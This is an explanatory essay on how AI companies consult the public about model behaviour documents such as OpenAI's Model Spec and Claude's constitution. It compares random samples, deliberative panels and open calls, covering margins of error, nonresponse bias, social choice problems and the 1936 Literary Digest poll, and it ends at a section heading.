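# Asking the public how AI should behave: random samples, deliberative panels and open mass response

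## What AI companies ask the public, and what the answers are meant to show

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write documents describing how they want the models to behave. Some also ask people outside the company what those documents should say. They commission surveys, convene panels whose members study a question and discuss it, and post forms that anyone can fill in. These methods borrow from opinion polls, citizens' assemblies and the comment periods that governments hold before making a regulation. As with those older methods, how people came to answer limits what their answers can show. A thousand replies may be good evidence of what a whole country thinks, or almost no evidence of it.

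### Behaviour documents and their authors

A behaviour document is a company's written account of how its model should act. The two best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They rest on different principles, which matters to anyone who hopes to have the public's answers included in one.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every rule in the Spec has a level of authority, as does every instruction from a user or from a developer who builds a product on the model. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Hard rules rank highest, and no user or developer can switch them off. One of them prohibits helping with a bomb. Defaults rank below hard rules and are the model's best guess at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. Some defaults, such as tone, can change with the context. Only an explicit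 instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, because OpenAI wants any departure from them to be visible to the person who asked for it.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI regrouped its Model Spec under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

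Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* lists some things Claude should never do, but Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and explain its reasons, since rules often fail in unanticipated situations. It acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than a rule and harder to check. If a survey found that most people want an assistant to keep its political views to itself, that finding could go into the Model Spec almost word for word, as a default. In a document like Claude's constitution, it would more likely become one consideration among many, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had made any difference.

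Company staff write most of both documents. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final version. Amanda Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic also lists several Claude models among the contributors. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, outside experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped with the January 2026 version. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had not settled who must approve an amendment. This also affects public input, because people who send in views cannot know whom they have to persuade.

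Both documents describe how the models are meant to behave. Anthropic, announcing *Claude's new constitution* (2026), warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it, and OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. A reply that annoys a user may therefore reflect a bad rule, or a good rule that training failed to instil. One reason OpenAI gives for publishing the Spec is that it lets people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. A company that asks users only whether they liked a reply learns rather little about whether its rules are right.

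### Why companies ask

OpenAI's first reason for asking the public is that intelligence alone is not enough to decide which trade-offs to make between values, although in mathematics a cleverer model can often find the right answer without detailed rules. Reasonable people mean different things by "helpful and safe". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reported a survey of over 1,000 people, therefore opens with the claim that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

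Public feedback also turns up confusing passages and odd cases that staff missed, and OpenAI counts such reports among the regular causes of revisions. *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes feedback sessions on political topics that OpenAI held with users and with civil society organisations across the political spectrum.

Another reason to consult the public is to gain its trust. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the public fears AI and doubts the companies and governments in charge of it, and that consultation would improve policy and win back some confidence. He worked on a consultation programme at Meta and writes as a practitioner and advocate. He cites Taiwan, where citizens' trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 while it was introducing new digital tools for participation. Much else changed in Taiwan over those six years,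 so the figures cannot show how much of the rise came from the consultations. They also measure trust in a government, which voters can remove, unlike a company.

Voters seem to want a say in AI development, though some of the evidence comes from a sponsored poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. It is hard to imagine another result when the choice is worded that way. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, which is a reason to doubt that millions of people are waiting to comment on a behaviour document.

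### An invented example

One question can carry the argument from here on. Should an assistant, by default, give its own opinion on a contested political question when a user asks for it? The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults use AI regularly, and that 54% of them say yes. Among the other 70% of adults, only 34% say yes. The share of all adults who say yes is then

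$$0.30 \times 0.54 + 0.70 \times 0.34 = 0.162 + 0.238 = 0.40.$$

Most regular users favour the opinionated assistant, but most adults do not. Both counts are correct, but a company that announced "most people want this" would be right only about its regular users, not the country as a whole.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default on topics where political or cultural viewpoints compete, and to help users explore several perspectives. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and counted voicing personal opinions as one form of bias. The October 2026 revision kept the objective default. In an example from the revision, reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has told ChatGPT that he is a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme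 Court ruling, unless he has explicitly asked for a partisan view.

A respondent could accept a model arguing one side of an issue if a user asks it to, but object to it giving its own opinion on request. If a questionnaire combined the two in one question, the resulting percentage would not measure support for either, even if the sample were carefully drawn.

### Three ways of asking

Every exercise has a target population, the people whose views the result is meant to describe, such as all adults in a country or all users of a product. Companies do not always name theirs, and the invented figures show why readers should insist that they do.

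To build a probability sample, researchers draw names or addresses at random from the target population, so that every member has a known, non-zero chance of being invited. Because the selection is random, they can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population, at least to the extent that the people they invite respond.

In an open call, the company publishes a question and anyone who sees it may reply. OpenAI did this with the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. It kept the feedback form open until 22 May and encouraged everyone with an interest to complete it, regardless of technical expertise, as ZDNET reported in *OpenAI's new Model Spec*. It invited comments again with the October 2026 revision, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). People who answer an open call select themselves. This does no harm if they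 resemble the people who didn't reply, but no one can tell from the replies alone whether they do.

Organisers choose the members of a deliberative panel by lot or by quota (for example, a set number of women or of people over 65). They may pick members as randomly as a pollster would. The panel differs from a survey because its members receive information and discuss it before giving their views.

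The way an exercise selects its respondents is separate from the channel through which they reply, though people often confuse the two. A questionnaire that researchers mail to randomly drawn addresses belongs to a probability sample, but the same questionnaire printed in a newspaper for any reader to return is an open call. Similarly, an online survey link that works only for randomly chosen people with personal codes serves a probability sample, but it becomes an open call if the company puts it on its home page and drops the codes. Descriptions such as "online poll" and "postal consultation" therefore leave out how respondents were selected, which is what a reader most needs to know.

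Opt-in panels are standing lists of volunteers that survey firms keep. They do not fit neatly into this scheme because the firm decides whom to invite and can match the sample to population totals by age or region, but it can choose only among people who signed up.

### Four things the answers might show

A company that reports on such an exercise may be making any of four claims, and evidence that strongly supports one can be worthless for another.

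A company may claim to know how many people hold a view. "Forty per cent of adults say yes" is a statement about all adults, most of whom the company did not ask. To support it, the company needs a stated target population, respondents whose chance of taking part did not depend on their opinion, and a question they all understood in roughly the same way. A probability sample comes closest to meeting these conditions. The number of replies matters only once they are met.

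A company may instead want to know which views and reasons exist, and one person's answer can be enough to show that a view exists. For example, a blind respondent who uses a screen reader might write that a long two-sided essay buries the short answer she wanted. The company would then know of a problem it had overlooked, and could find out later how many users share it. Surveys can easily miss rare views. If one adult in 10,000 holds some view, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of including nobody who holds it ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$). An open call with a blank text box and a wide readership does better, although the company can never be sure that the list of reasons is complete.

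The claim about what people would think once informed is harder to support, because it concerns opinions that most of the population do not yet have. Learning that an assistant's opinions depend on how the company trained the model might put off someone who had liked the idea of an assistant with opinions, or persuade someone else that a model with leanings should show those leanings. Measuring such changes is the purpose of a deliberative panel, and a survey that opens with a paragraph of background is a poor substitute. Organisers have to ask participants the same questions before and after informing them, use briefing materials that both sides accept as fair, and preferably include a comparison group that answers twice without attending.

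Finally, a company may claim that people had a say. This claim is about procedure and has little to do with how opinion is distributed. It depends on whether affected people heard of the exercise and could take part, and whether anyone read what they wrote while it could still change the decision. An open call can be good evidence for the claim even if its respondents are very atypical, while a flawless random sample of 1,000 is weak evidence because almost everyone else in the country had no chance to speak. Whether companies owe people that chance is a separate question.

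Survey results can mislead when people use evidence for one claim to support another. OpenAI reported that the people it surveyed in 2025 largely agreed with the Model Spec. An honest count of their answers is enough to support that claim, but extending it to "the public" requires knowing how those people came to be in the survey.

### Whose views, measured how, combined how

Seth Baum reached a similar conclusion through philosophy in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which examines proposals to make AI follow the aggregate ethical views of society. He was writing about systems that would learn those views for themselves, but his argument also applies to a company using a questionnaire. There is no single aggregate view to find, because designers must first make three choices that can each change the result, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

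Standing is the choice of whose views count. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Faster driving shortens their journey but exposes everyone else to more pollution. He cites a study in which the programming of such cars changed their energy use per mile by 13%, so the choice would matter across the world's traffic. He also considers children (about a quarter of humanity is under 15), future generations and animals, none of whom answer surveys. In the invented example, the outcome depends only on standing, because the majority of users and the majority of adults favour different answers.

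Measurement is the choice of how to find out a person's views, and the method can affect the answer. Baum points to a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the annual rate ran from −6% to infinity. He judges that much of the spread came from the procedures. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving suggests that she prefers speed, but when asked she says she prefers fuel economy, and either could be taken as her true view. A company faces the same problem if users say in a survey that they want a neutral assistant but then, shown two replies side by side, pick the one that expresses an opinion.

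Aggregation is the choice of how to combine individual views into one. Baum uses a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, which also fits the running example. Suppose the assistant could give its opinion, set out both sides, or decline to discuss the matter, and the public is split into three equal groups (again invented).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
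| Group 1 | Opinion | Both sides | Decline |
| Group 2 | Both sides | Decline | Opinion |
| Group 3 | Decline | Opinion | Both sides |

Two of the three groups would rather the AI give an opinion than present both sides, two prefer presenting both sides to declining, and two prefer declining to giving an opinion, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever behaviour the company adopts, a two-thirds majority would prefer a different one. If the questionnaire offers only two of the options, the company's choice of which two to include in effect decides the winner.

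Giving more weight to strongly held views might break the circle. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a strong preference among 10% of humanity might counter a muddled one among 60%. But then somebody has to compare how strongly different people feel, and some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything else.

A company cannot avoid these choices by putting them to the public too, because it would first have to decide who can vote on the question of who votes. Baum gives the example of the first votes to enfranchise women, in which only men took part. He concludes that developers cannot avoid making their own ethical decisions by consulting society, and this seems right. His larger conclusion, that the case for following society's views is weak, does not follow as easily. He grants that consultation can reduce how much designers impose their own views.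 That reduction is worthwhile for a company where a few dozen employees would otherwise decide among themselves.

### From "most people prefer X" to "the model should do X"

Reports of public-input exercises often move from a percentage to a rule in one sentence. Written out, the argument has at least seven premises.

1. Most respondents said that they prefer X.
2. Most of the target population would say the same.
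3. The target population contains the people whose views ought to count on this question.
4. What they said reflects what they prefer, in a sense of "prefer" that deserves weight.
5. If most of the people whose views count prefer X, that is a good enough reason to make X the rule.
6. No right, law or serious harm stands in the way of X.
7. The authors can write X down as guidance that a model is able to follow.

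Therefore the model should do X.

Survey methods help find out what people prefer and can justify generalizing from respondents to the population. They can't show that a majority preference is reason enough for a rule. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, distinguishes social aggregation, which deals with the fact that people hold different values, from moral aggregation, which combines values and uncertain facts into a judgement about what to do. A survey is a tool for social aggregation, but a conclusion about how AI should behave also requires moral aggregation, so a critic can accept every number in a survey report and still reject the rule based on it.

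The last premise is questionable because written principles don't settle every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model working under written principles with a judge working under law, and asks whose values should guide the decision when the text doesn't determine it. For example, "Do not give political opinions" leaves open whether vaccine mandates or the history of a war count as political. The public approved the sentence without settling those cases, so the model will have to settle them, in a way that depends on the company's training.

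Critics of the argument mostly dispute that the recorded preferences deserve weight, because people may not know enough. Few respondents have considered what it would mean for one system to offer the same political opinion to millions of users in the week before an election, and a view formed in ten seconds on a phone is a poor basis for a rule. Deliberative panels try to address this by giving weight only to informed preferences. Seth Baum is wary of this remedy because groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and because long reflection has led some philosophers to conclusions that almost everyone else finds appalling, such as the view that humanity ought to stop having children. More thought changes opinions, but judging whether it improves them requires a separate standard.

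Preferences may also be unjust. A majority might want the assistant to treat a minority's religion as a joke, and a larger or better sample would only measure the prejudice more exactly. Here the objection falls on the claim that majority preference is reason enough, and it seems to me*—*

as it has to most defenders of minority rights*—*decisive wherever the rule would do someone serious harm. Seth Baum cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have base or evil preferences, in which case averaging over more people makes the outcome worse.

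Interested parties can also shape the public's preferences. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) points out that once AI systems follow society's values, anyone who wants to influence the systems has a motive to change those values. Some of that influence is ordinary persuasion, and Baum accepts that telling good influence from bad requires an ethical view. Defenders of public input must therefore again rely on a judgement that the public's answers did not supply.

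The best reply concedes a lot. It excludes hard rules from what the public decides, so no majority can vote for help with a bomb or for contempt towards a minority. The public decides only defaults on which informed and decent people differ. The company has to choose some default in these cases, since a model asked for its opinion must respond in some way. No expert can say which default is correct, so deferring to the people who will live with it is at least as fair as deferring to the taste of the staff, and those who are outvoted can usually change the setting for themselves. Rose proposes a similar division of labour, in which the public defines values and priorities and experts handle implementation.

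This reply works for many questions, but the company still decides which questions it covers. When OpenAI removed most of its style guidance in October 2026, it reasoned that style should follow each user's preferences. thezvi found that the deletions included a section telling the model to love humanity, and he objected that this had never been a matter of style. Defaults also affect outcomes even when people can change them. Seth Baum gives the example of organ donation, where more people become donors when consent is the default and they have to opt out.

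The political-opinion question is a borderline case, but it belongs to the class. Users who dislike the default can ask for something else. Adults who never use an assistant have no setting to change, but they live under governments that its users help elect, which is a reason to count the 70% as well as the 30%.

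## Drawing a random sample of the public

A company can find out whether most adults want an assistant with political opinions by asking about a thousand of them, as long as they are chosen at random. With random selection, people who strongly want an opinionated assistant are no more likely to be invited than people who have never heard of one. It is harder to account for people who don't reply, or who answer a question they have never thought about.

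### From a list of addresses to a set of answers

Once researchers have chosen a target population, they need a list that covers it. In the US they often use the Postal Service's file of delivery addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). A company that wants to hear only from its users can use its account records, but it would have to allow for people with several accounts, and the records would omit every adult who doesn't use the product.

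Drawing homes from the postal file is called address-based sampling. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes one such survey, from the draw to the final weights. The polling firm SSRS drew 19,860 addresses at random and posted each a letter, with two $1 bills visible from outside the envelope. The file lists homes rather than people, so the letter asked for the adult with the next birthday. Without that instruction, whoever opened the post would tend to answer. The chosen adult could reply online or by phone. Households that didn't respond got a postcard and another letter, then a paper questionnaire with a $5 bill, then a second copy of the questionnaire. Everyone who completed the survey received $10.

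After about 20 weeks, SSRS had 5,511 replies: 2,473 online, 2,694 on paper and 344 by phone. An online-only survey would have lost more than half of these people, and those who wait for a paper form may well use chatbots less than those who reply online. After excluding 1,403 ineligible addresses, most of which did not exist, SSRS calculated a response rate of 30%. Pew Research Center (2026) reported a rate of 29% for the previous year's survey.

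The payments alone come to about $170,000, based on $2 for each of 19,860 homes, $5 for each of the roughly 15,500 that got a paper form and $10 for each respondent. Printing, postage and staff add to the cost.

The last step is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Some of the weighting corrects for unequal chances of selection. If the lottery picks the home of someone who lives alone, that person is certain to be invited, but someone in a household of four adults has only a one-in-four chance and must therefore count for more. SSRS then adjusted the weights to match official figures for age, education, race, region, the 2024 vote and other characteristics, repeating the adjustments until the sample matched all of them at once. It also capped the most extreme weights so that no single respondent counted for too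 much.

### Panels that answer within a week

Few companies will wait five months for an answer. The usual solution is to recruit people at random once and then survey them many times. Pew's American Trends Panel does this, and has drawn its new members from the postal file since 2018. Unlike with an opt-in panel, people can't volunteer to join.

In August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 panel members that Pew invited responded within seven days, which is 92%. That figure leaves out everyone who was lost along the way. About 12% of the people originally approached answered a recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active by August. Multiplying the four rates gives

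$$0.12 \times 0.74 \times 0.40 \times 0.92 \approx 0.03,$$

so about three in every hundred people approached ended up in the results. The research institute NORC also sends interviewers to people's doors when it recruits for its panel, AmeriSpeak, and does somewhat better. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for a July survey that collected 1,165 responses in five days.

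Asking a few questions this way is cheap. NORC and SSRS both run omnibus surveys, in which several clients buy questions on a shared questionnaire. NORC charges $1,000 for each of the first five questions, with a minimum of three, and delivers answers from 1,000 adults in about a week. SSRS's *Opinion Panel Omnibus* (2025) lists a price of $1,000 for each of the first three questions and $750 for each one after that. A company could ask about political opinions and two other defaults for $3,000. A whole questionnaire costs much more, and RAND's *American Parents Panel Pricing* quotes $45,750 for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 parents. Even so, when an AI company has questions for American adults, cost is a weak reason to post an open form instead.

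### The margin of error

Score each respondent 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $p$ be the share of all adults who would say yes. The score of one randomly chosen adult has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, so the standard deviation of the average is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In large samples the average follows a bell curve closely, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If 40% of 1,000 random respondents in the invented example say yes, then

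$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{1000}} \approx 0.030.$$

The researchers would report 40%, plus or minus 3.0 points. If they repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true share. The formula for the margin of error doesn't include the country's population, so a sample of 1,000 people is almost as precise for the US as for Luxembourg. Halving the margin takes four times as many respondents.

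The margin is wider for part of the sample. About 300 of the 1,000 adults would be regular AI users. If 54% of them say yes, the margin is 5.6 points and the range runs from about 48% to 60%. The survey would therefore rule out a majority among all adults, but it could not establish one among the users. The researchers would need about 600 users, and so about 2,000 adults, to raise the lower end of the users' range to 50%.

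All of this assumes that every respondent counts equally, which is no longer true after weighting. When a few people carry large weights, the result depends heavily on who those few happened to be. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect, and often approximate it as

$$\text{design effect} \approx 1 + \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the weights}}{\text{mean of the weights}}\right)^2.$$

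If half of the respondents count 1.7 times and the other half 0.3 times, the design effect is about 1.5. The number of respondents divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the size of an equally accurate simple random sample. For 1,000 respondents that is 667, and the margin of error on the 40% grows from 3.0 to 3.7 points.

Real surveys are often less precise. One NORC survey of 1,144 people had a design effect of 1.81 and a published margin of 3.90 points, which is what the formula gives at $p = 0.5$, where the margin is largest. Pew's 5,511 postal respondents gave the same precision as a simple random sample of 2,994. A pollster that weights a sample of 1,000 and reports a margin of 3.1 points has probably left out the design effect.

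### When the people who reply are different

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. If 5,000 people receive an invitation and 1,000 answer, it takes no account of the other 4,000. The bias they cause depends on how many they are and how differently they would have answered. Write $RR$ for the response rate, $M_R$ for the respondents' mean and $M_{NR}$ for the nonrespondents' mean. The true mean is $RR \times M_R + (1-RR) \times M_{NR}$, and subtracting it from $M_R$ leaves

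$$\text{bias} = (1 - RR)(M_R - M_{NR}).$$

The European Survey Research Association, or ESRA (2026), uses this form in a statement on response rates.

Suppose that 20% of the people invited respond, and that 43% of respondents say yes, while 39.25% of the rest would have said yes. The true share is 40%, so the survey result is $0.80 \times 3.75 = 3$ points too high. Collecting 10,000 replies instead of 1,000 would cut the margin of error to about one point but would not reduce this bias.

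Interest in AI could produce exactly these figures. If regular users are more willing to reply, and so make up 45% of respondents rather than 30%, the percentage saying yes becomes $0.45 \times 54 + 0.55 \times 34 = 43$. Researchers who asked about AI use, and who knew the true 30% from a better survey, could weight the users back down and recover the 40%. Pew weights its panel in a similar way, using its postal survey as the benchmark for internet use, religion and party. Weighting fully corrects the invented example only because the users who reply have the same views as those who don't. If the users who replied were also the most enthusiastic, weighting would leave some of the bias in place.

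The formula also shows why a very low response rate can do less damage than one might expect. If the gap between respondents and nonrespondents stays at 3.75 points, the bias is 2.6 points at a response rate of 30% and 3.6 points at 3%. But the gap may be much wider without anyone knowing. If 43% of respondents say yes, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 13% to 83% at a 30% response rate, and from 1% to 98% at 3%. Only evidence can settle how large the gaps tend to be.

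*The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) pooled 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias. Across 959 estimates, it found very little correlation between response rate and bias, according to the blog post *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017). This may be partly because a survey has a single response rate, while its bias varies from question to question. Brick and Tourangeau later reanalysed the same data survey by survey, and their results depended somewhat on how they combined each survey's biases into one score.

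Later studies disagree about whether higher response rates go with less bias. A 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers by Cornesse and Bosnjak found that they did. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, report the contrary from 776 European surveys conducted between 1999 and 2020. They used a check that needs no outside data. Among married couples who live alone together, half of the people are women (setting aside a few same-sex couples), so a sample that is far from half women has missed more of one sex than the other. Response rates fell by 7 or 8 points a decade, but this bias did not grow. It was still common. In each project, between 20% and 25% of the surveys differed from half by a margin that chance alone should produce in only 5%.

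That result is only modestly reassuring for someone surveying Americans about AI, because husbands and wives may respond equally often even if AI enthusiasts and sceptics do not. The European surveys also had typical response rates of around 50% or 60%, far above those of the American panels. Pew compared two telephone surveys with response rates closer to the panels', one at 9% and the other at 22%. Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* says that both broadly matched government and other outside data. SSRS acknowledges that people who join panels are more civically engaged than the public, and it weights on volunteering and contact with neighbours to compensate. If panel members also trust institutions more, that could affect answers about what a company's model should be allowed to do.

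ESRA calls response rates "neither sufficient nor irrelevant" for judging this kind of bias, which seems right. When the rate is low, it helps to ask why people replied to this particular survey and whether their reasons are related to their answers. An invitation headed "Tell us what you think of AI" would attract people who care about AI. An omnibus survey, which mixes AI questions with questions on other subjects, largely avoids this problem.

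Researchers with a random sample can also check whether nonresponse has biased their results. Maslovskaya, Lynn and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Futures Position Statement on Response Rates*, point out that only probability sampling gives researchers data common to the people who replied and the people who didn't, which they can use to assess the bias and adjust for it. They know at least where the households that didn't reply are. They can also compare the people who answered at once with those who answered only after getting a paper form and a $5 bill. If the two groups have similar political opinions, it is a little less likely that the people who never answered have very different ones.

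### Small groups and missing lists

A random sample of 1,000 adults contains, on average, ten members of a group that makes up 1% of adults, which is too few to give a useful percentage. Estimates for larger groups can also be imprecise. Pew's August survey included only 252 adults born in 2001 or later, who are among the people a chatbot company most wants to hear from, and the margin of error for them was 7.5 percentage points. In AP-NORC's July survey, the margin for political independents was 8.2 points.

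One remedy is to invite more people from the group, then give each of their answers less weight so that the group isn't overrepresented in the results. Neighbourhoods that are at least 75% Hispanic and have low levels of education hold 1.4% of US addresses, but Pew took 9.5% of its postal sample from them. SSRS sells extra panel interviews for between $12.50 and $20 each, plus fixed fees. Inviting more people works only when researchers know where to find the group. The postal file doesn't show which homes contain someone who uses a screen reader, though a panel that has already asked its members about disabilities can narrow the search.

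Outside the United States, there may be no list to sample from. European researchers often have population registers, and 649 of the 776 surveys that Jabkowski and colleagues studied used registers of individuals or households. The other 127 sampled areas, where interviewers typically have to find the homes on the ground. Most of the 776 surveys relied on face-to-face interviews, and average fieldwork lasted 75 to 132 days, depending on the project. Pew Research Center again used face-to-face interviews for its spring 2026 survey of global attitudes, according to its *Methodology*. Most countries have nothing as cheap as the American postal file, so a company with users everywhere will be tempted to draw its random samples in a few rich countries and call the result public opinion. It would then have decided whose views count on the basis of cost.

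### Questions people had not thought about

People usually answer survey questions whether or not they already had a view. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked members of opt-in panels in Germany and the US to rate, from 1 to 7, how important four features were to them when choosing AI services. Of the 1,800 Germans, 26.8% said they never used AI at work or at home, yet all 1,800 rated all four features. Some of the non-users may have had firm views about AI services, but others probably picked a number only because the survey asked for one. A random sample would have had the same problem, because random selection only changes who answers.

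Averages can hide whether respondents have a view at all. The feature that Germans rated lowest was AI that encourages positive social values and portrays "an aspirational view of society". Its mean of 4.43 was close to the scale's midpoint of 4, where people with moderate views and people with no view might both end up. Accuracy scored higher, at 5.14, but the item described a service that consistently gives accurate and reliable information, which respondents could endorse without giving anything up. A behaviour document mostly has to settle cases where two good things conflict, so a question meant to inform one should make clear what respondents would be giving up with each answer.

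Small changes of wording can matter just as much. One questionnaire might ask whether an assistant should "answer honestly when a user wants to know what it thinks about politics", and another whether "a technology company's chatbot should tell voters its political views". Both describe the same default, but the first would surely get more support. Researchers can measure the difference by giving each version to a random half of the sample. With 500 people in each half and about 40% saying yes, the margin of error on the difference is 6.1 points before any design effect, so smaller differences would be hard to tell from chance. Researchers can also offer "no opinion" as an answer and, before the survey starts, ask a few people to explain in their own words what the question means.

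Academic researchers on AI seldom report testing their study materials before collecting data. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed people about AI and found that 38 reported no such testing. Ten did not report where they found their participants. Fourteen claimed a nationally representative sample, but they used "representative" so inconsistently that the review describes an "illusion of representation". The review also cites British health research in which one survey put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%, while results for the majority group did not diverge in this way.

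The median sample in the quantitative studies was 607 people, above the 385 required by a popular rule for a margin of error of five percentage points. That rule comes from the margin-of-error formula and holds only for random samples. Applying it to volunteers from a website makes the results look more precise than they are. The review left out survey organisations such as Pew and Gallup, whose published methods address many of its complaints about disclosure.

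Tahaei and colleagues also ran their own pilot survey in six countries, and their experience supports testing questions first. When they discussed the draft with people who had lived in various countries, they learned that in Japanese a "story" about AI might mean a factual event or a rumour. They might never have learned this from the completed forms. A few conversations can catch such misreadings, and pilots and expert reviews can catch others. Translation alone is not enough, because a clear question can still rest on assumptions that people elsewhere don't share.

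Their deeper objection is about power. Respondents usually never see the results, and they cannot dispute the summary or influence what a company does with it. Even a perfectly designed survey would not solve this, as the critics acknowledge, though they say they don't want to discourage surveys altogether. The objection does little to weaken the 40% figure as a measure of opinion, but it is a strong reason not to cite the figure as proof that the public had a say.

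One of their suggestions, letting affected people help choose a questionnaire's topics as well as its wording, would help with both problems. Adults consulted early enough might say they care more about whether the assistant remembers their political opinions than whether it has its own.

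## Why a very large voluntary response can still be wrong

A company that skips the random draw can collect far more answers for the same money, because an open form costs little more to run for 100,000 people than for 1,000. The larger response also seems more reliable. The editors of the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly, trusted a large response in 1936, and their poll became one of the best-known failures in polling.

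### The Literary Digest poll

Before the 1936 presidential election, the Literary Digest mailed about 10 million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. The magazine had called the previous five elections correctly, but this time it forecast that Alf Landon, the Republican, would beat President Franklin Roosevelt. Its final count, which the website History Matters reprints, was 1,293,669 for Landon and 972,897 for Roosevelt, or 57% to 43%. (Landon's share is 54% if minor candidates are included.) In the election, Roosevelt won 62.5% of the votes cast for the two men and carried every state except Maine and Vermont. The poll underestimated his share by 19.6 percentage points, while a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of 0.06 points.

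Two newer polls with far smaller samples did better. In forecasts that *Time* printed next to the *Digest*'s, George Gallup expected Roosevelt to win 40 states and Archibald Crossley expected 37. Gallup's interviewers filled quotas, so his success is not evidence for random sampling.

Only people who had been mailed a postcard ballot could reply to the *Digest* poll, so it was not quite an open call. The error could therefore have come from the mailing list, the three-quarters of recipients who did not return the ballot, or both.

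### The mailing list or the missing replies

The usual explanation for the failure of the Literary Digest's 1936 poll is that its mailing list was skewed. The magazine took most of its names from telephone directories and car registrations, and during the Depression people with telephones and cars were richer than average and more likely to vote Republican. Gallup repeated this account throughout his career. *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) points out that he also had a business to promote, and it suited him to say that the old method relied on a bad list.

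Some of the best evidence against Gallup's explanation comes from his own organisation. In May 1937 a student named Don Cahalan persuaded it to ask people whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, whether they had returned it and how they had voted. The political scientist Peverill Squire analysed the answers in 1988 and concluded that the *Digest* poll would have picked Roosevelt if everyone on its list had replied. He still considered the flawed list the more important problem. By his rough calculation, it caused 11 points of the error and the missing replies caused 7.

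Lusinchi reweighted the same data to match the known response rate and the *Digest*'s published result, and came close to reversing that split. He estimated that 56.6% of the people on the list favoured Roosevelt, which leaves 5.9 points of error for the list. Among those who replied, 42.9% favoured Roosevelt, compared with 60.9% of those who did not. The formula for nonresponse bias in the previous section gives the rest:

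$$(1 - 0.238) \times (42.9 - 60.9) \approx -13.7 \text{ points}.$$

Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, but fewer than a fifth of Roosevelt's did.

Neither split is precise. Of the 764 people in the 1937 survey who remembered getting a ballot, 64% said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi could correct the respondents' votes because the *Digest* had published them, but he had no figures for the nonrespondents, so he applied the same correction to both. A second survey by Cahalan avoids some of these problems. He telephoned a random sample of 693 people from the *Digest*'s telephone list for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 80% responded. The respondents had split 53 to 47 for Landon, in a city that voted about evenly, and Landon's supporters were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to have returned their ballots. This is only one city, but the sample came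 from the kind of list that textbooks blame for the error. Nonresponse probably contributed more to the error than the list did, although the list biased the result in the same direction.

Lusinchi suspects that Landon's supporters used the ballot to express their anger at Roosevelt's policies. They returned it at higher rates than Roosevelt's supporters whether or not they owned a car or a telephone, although some of those differences may have been due to chance. An AI company should expect something similar from an open form about political opinions, since people who are angry about a chatbot's politics have more reason to fill it in than people who are content.

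### An exact expression for the error

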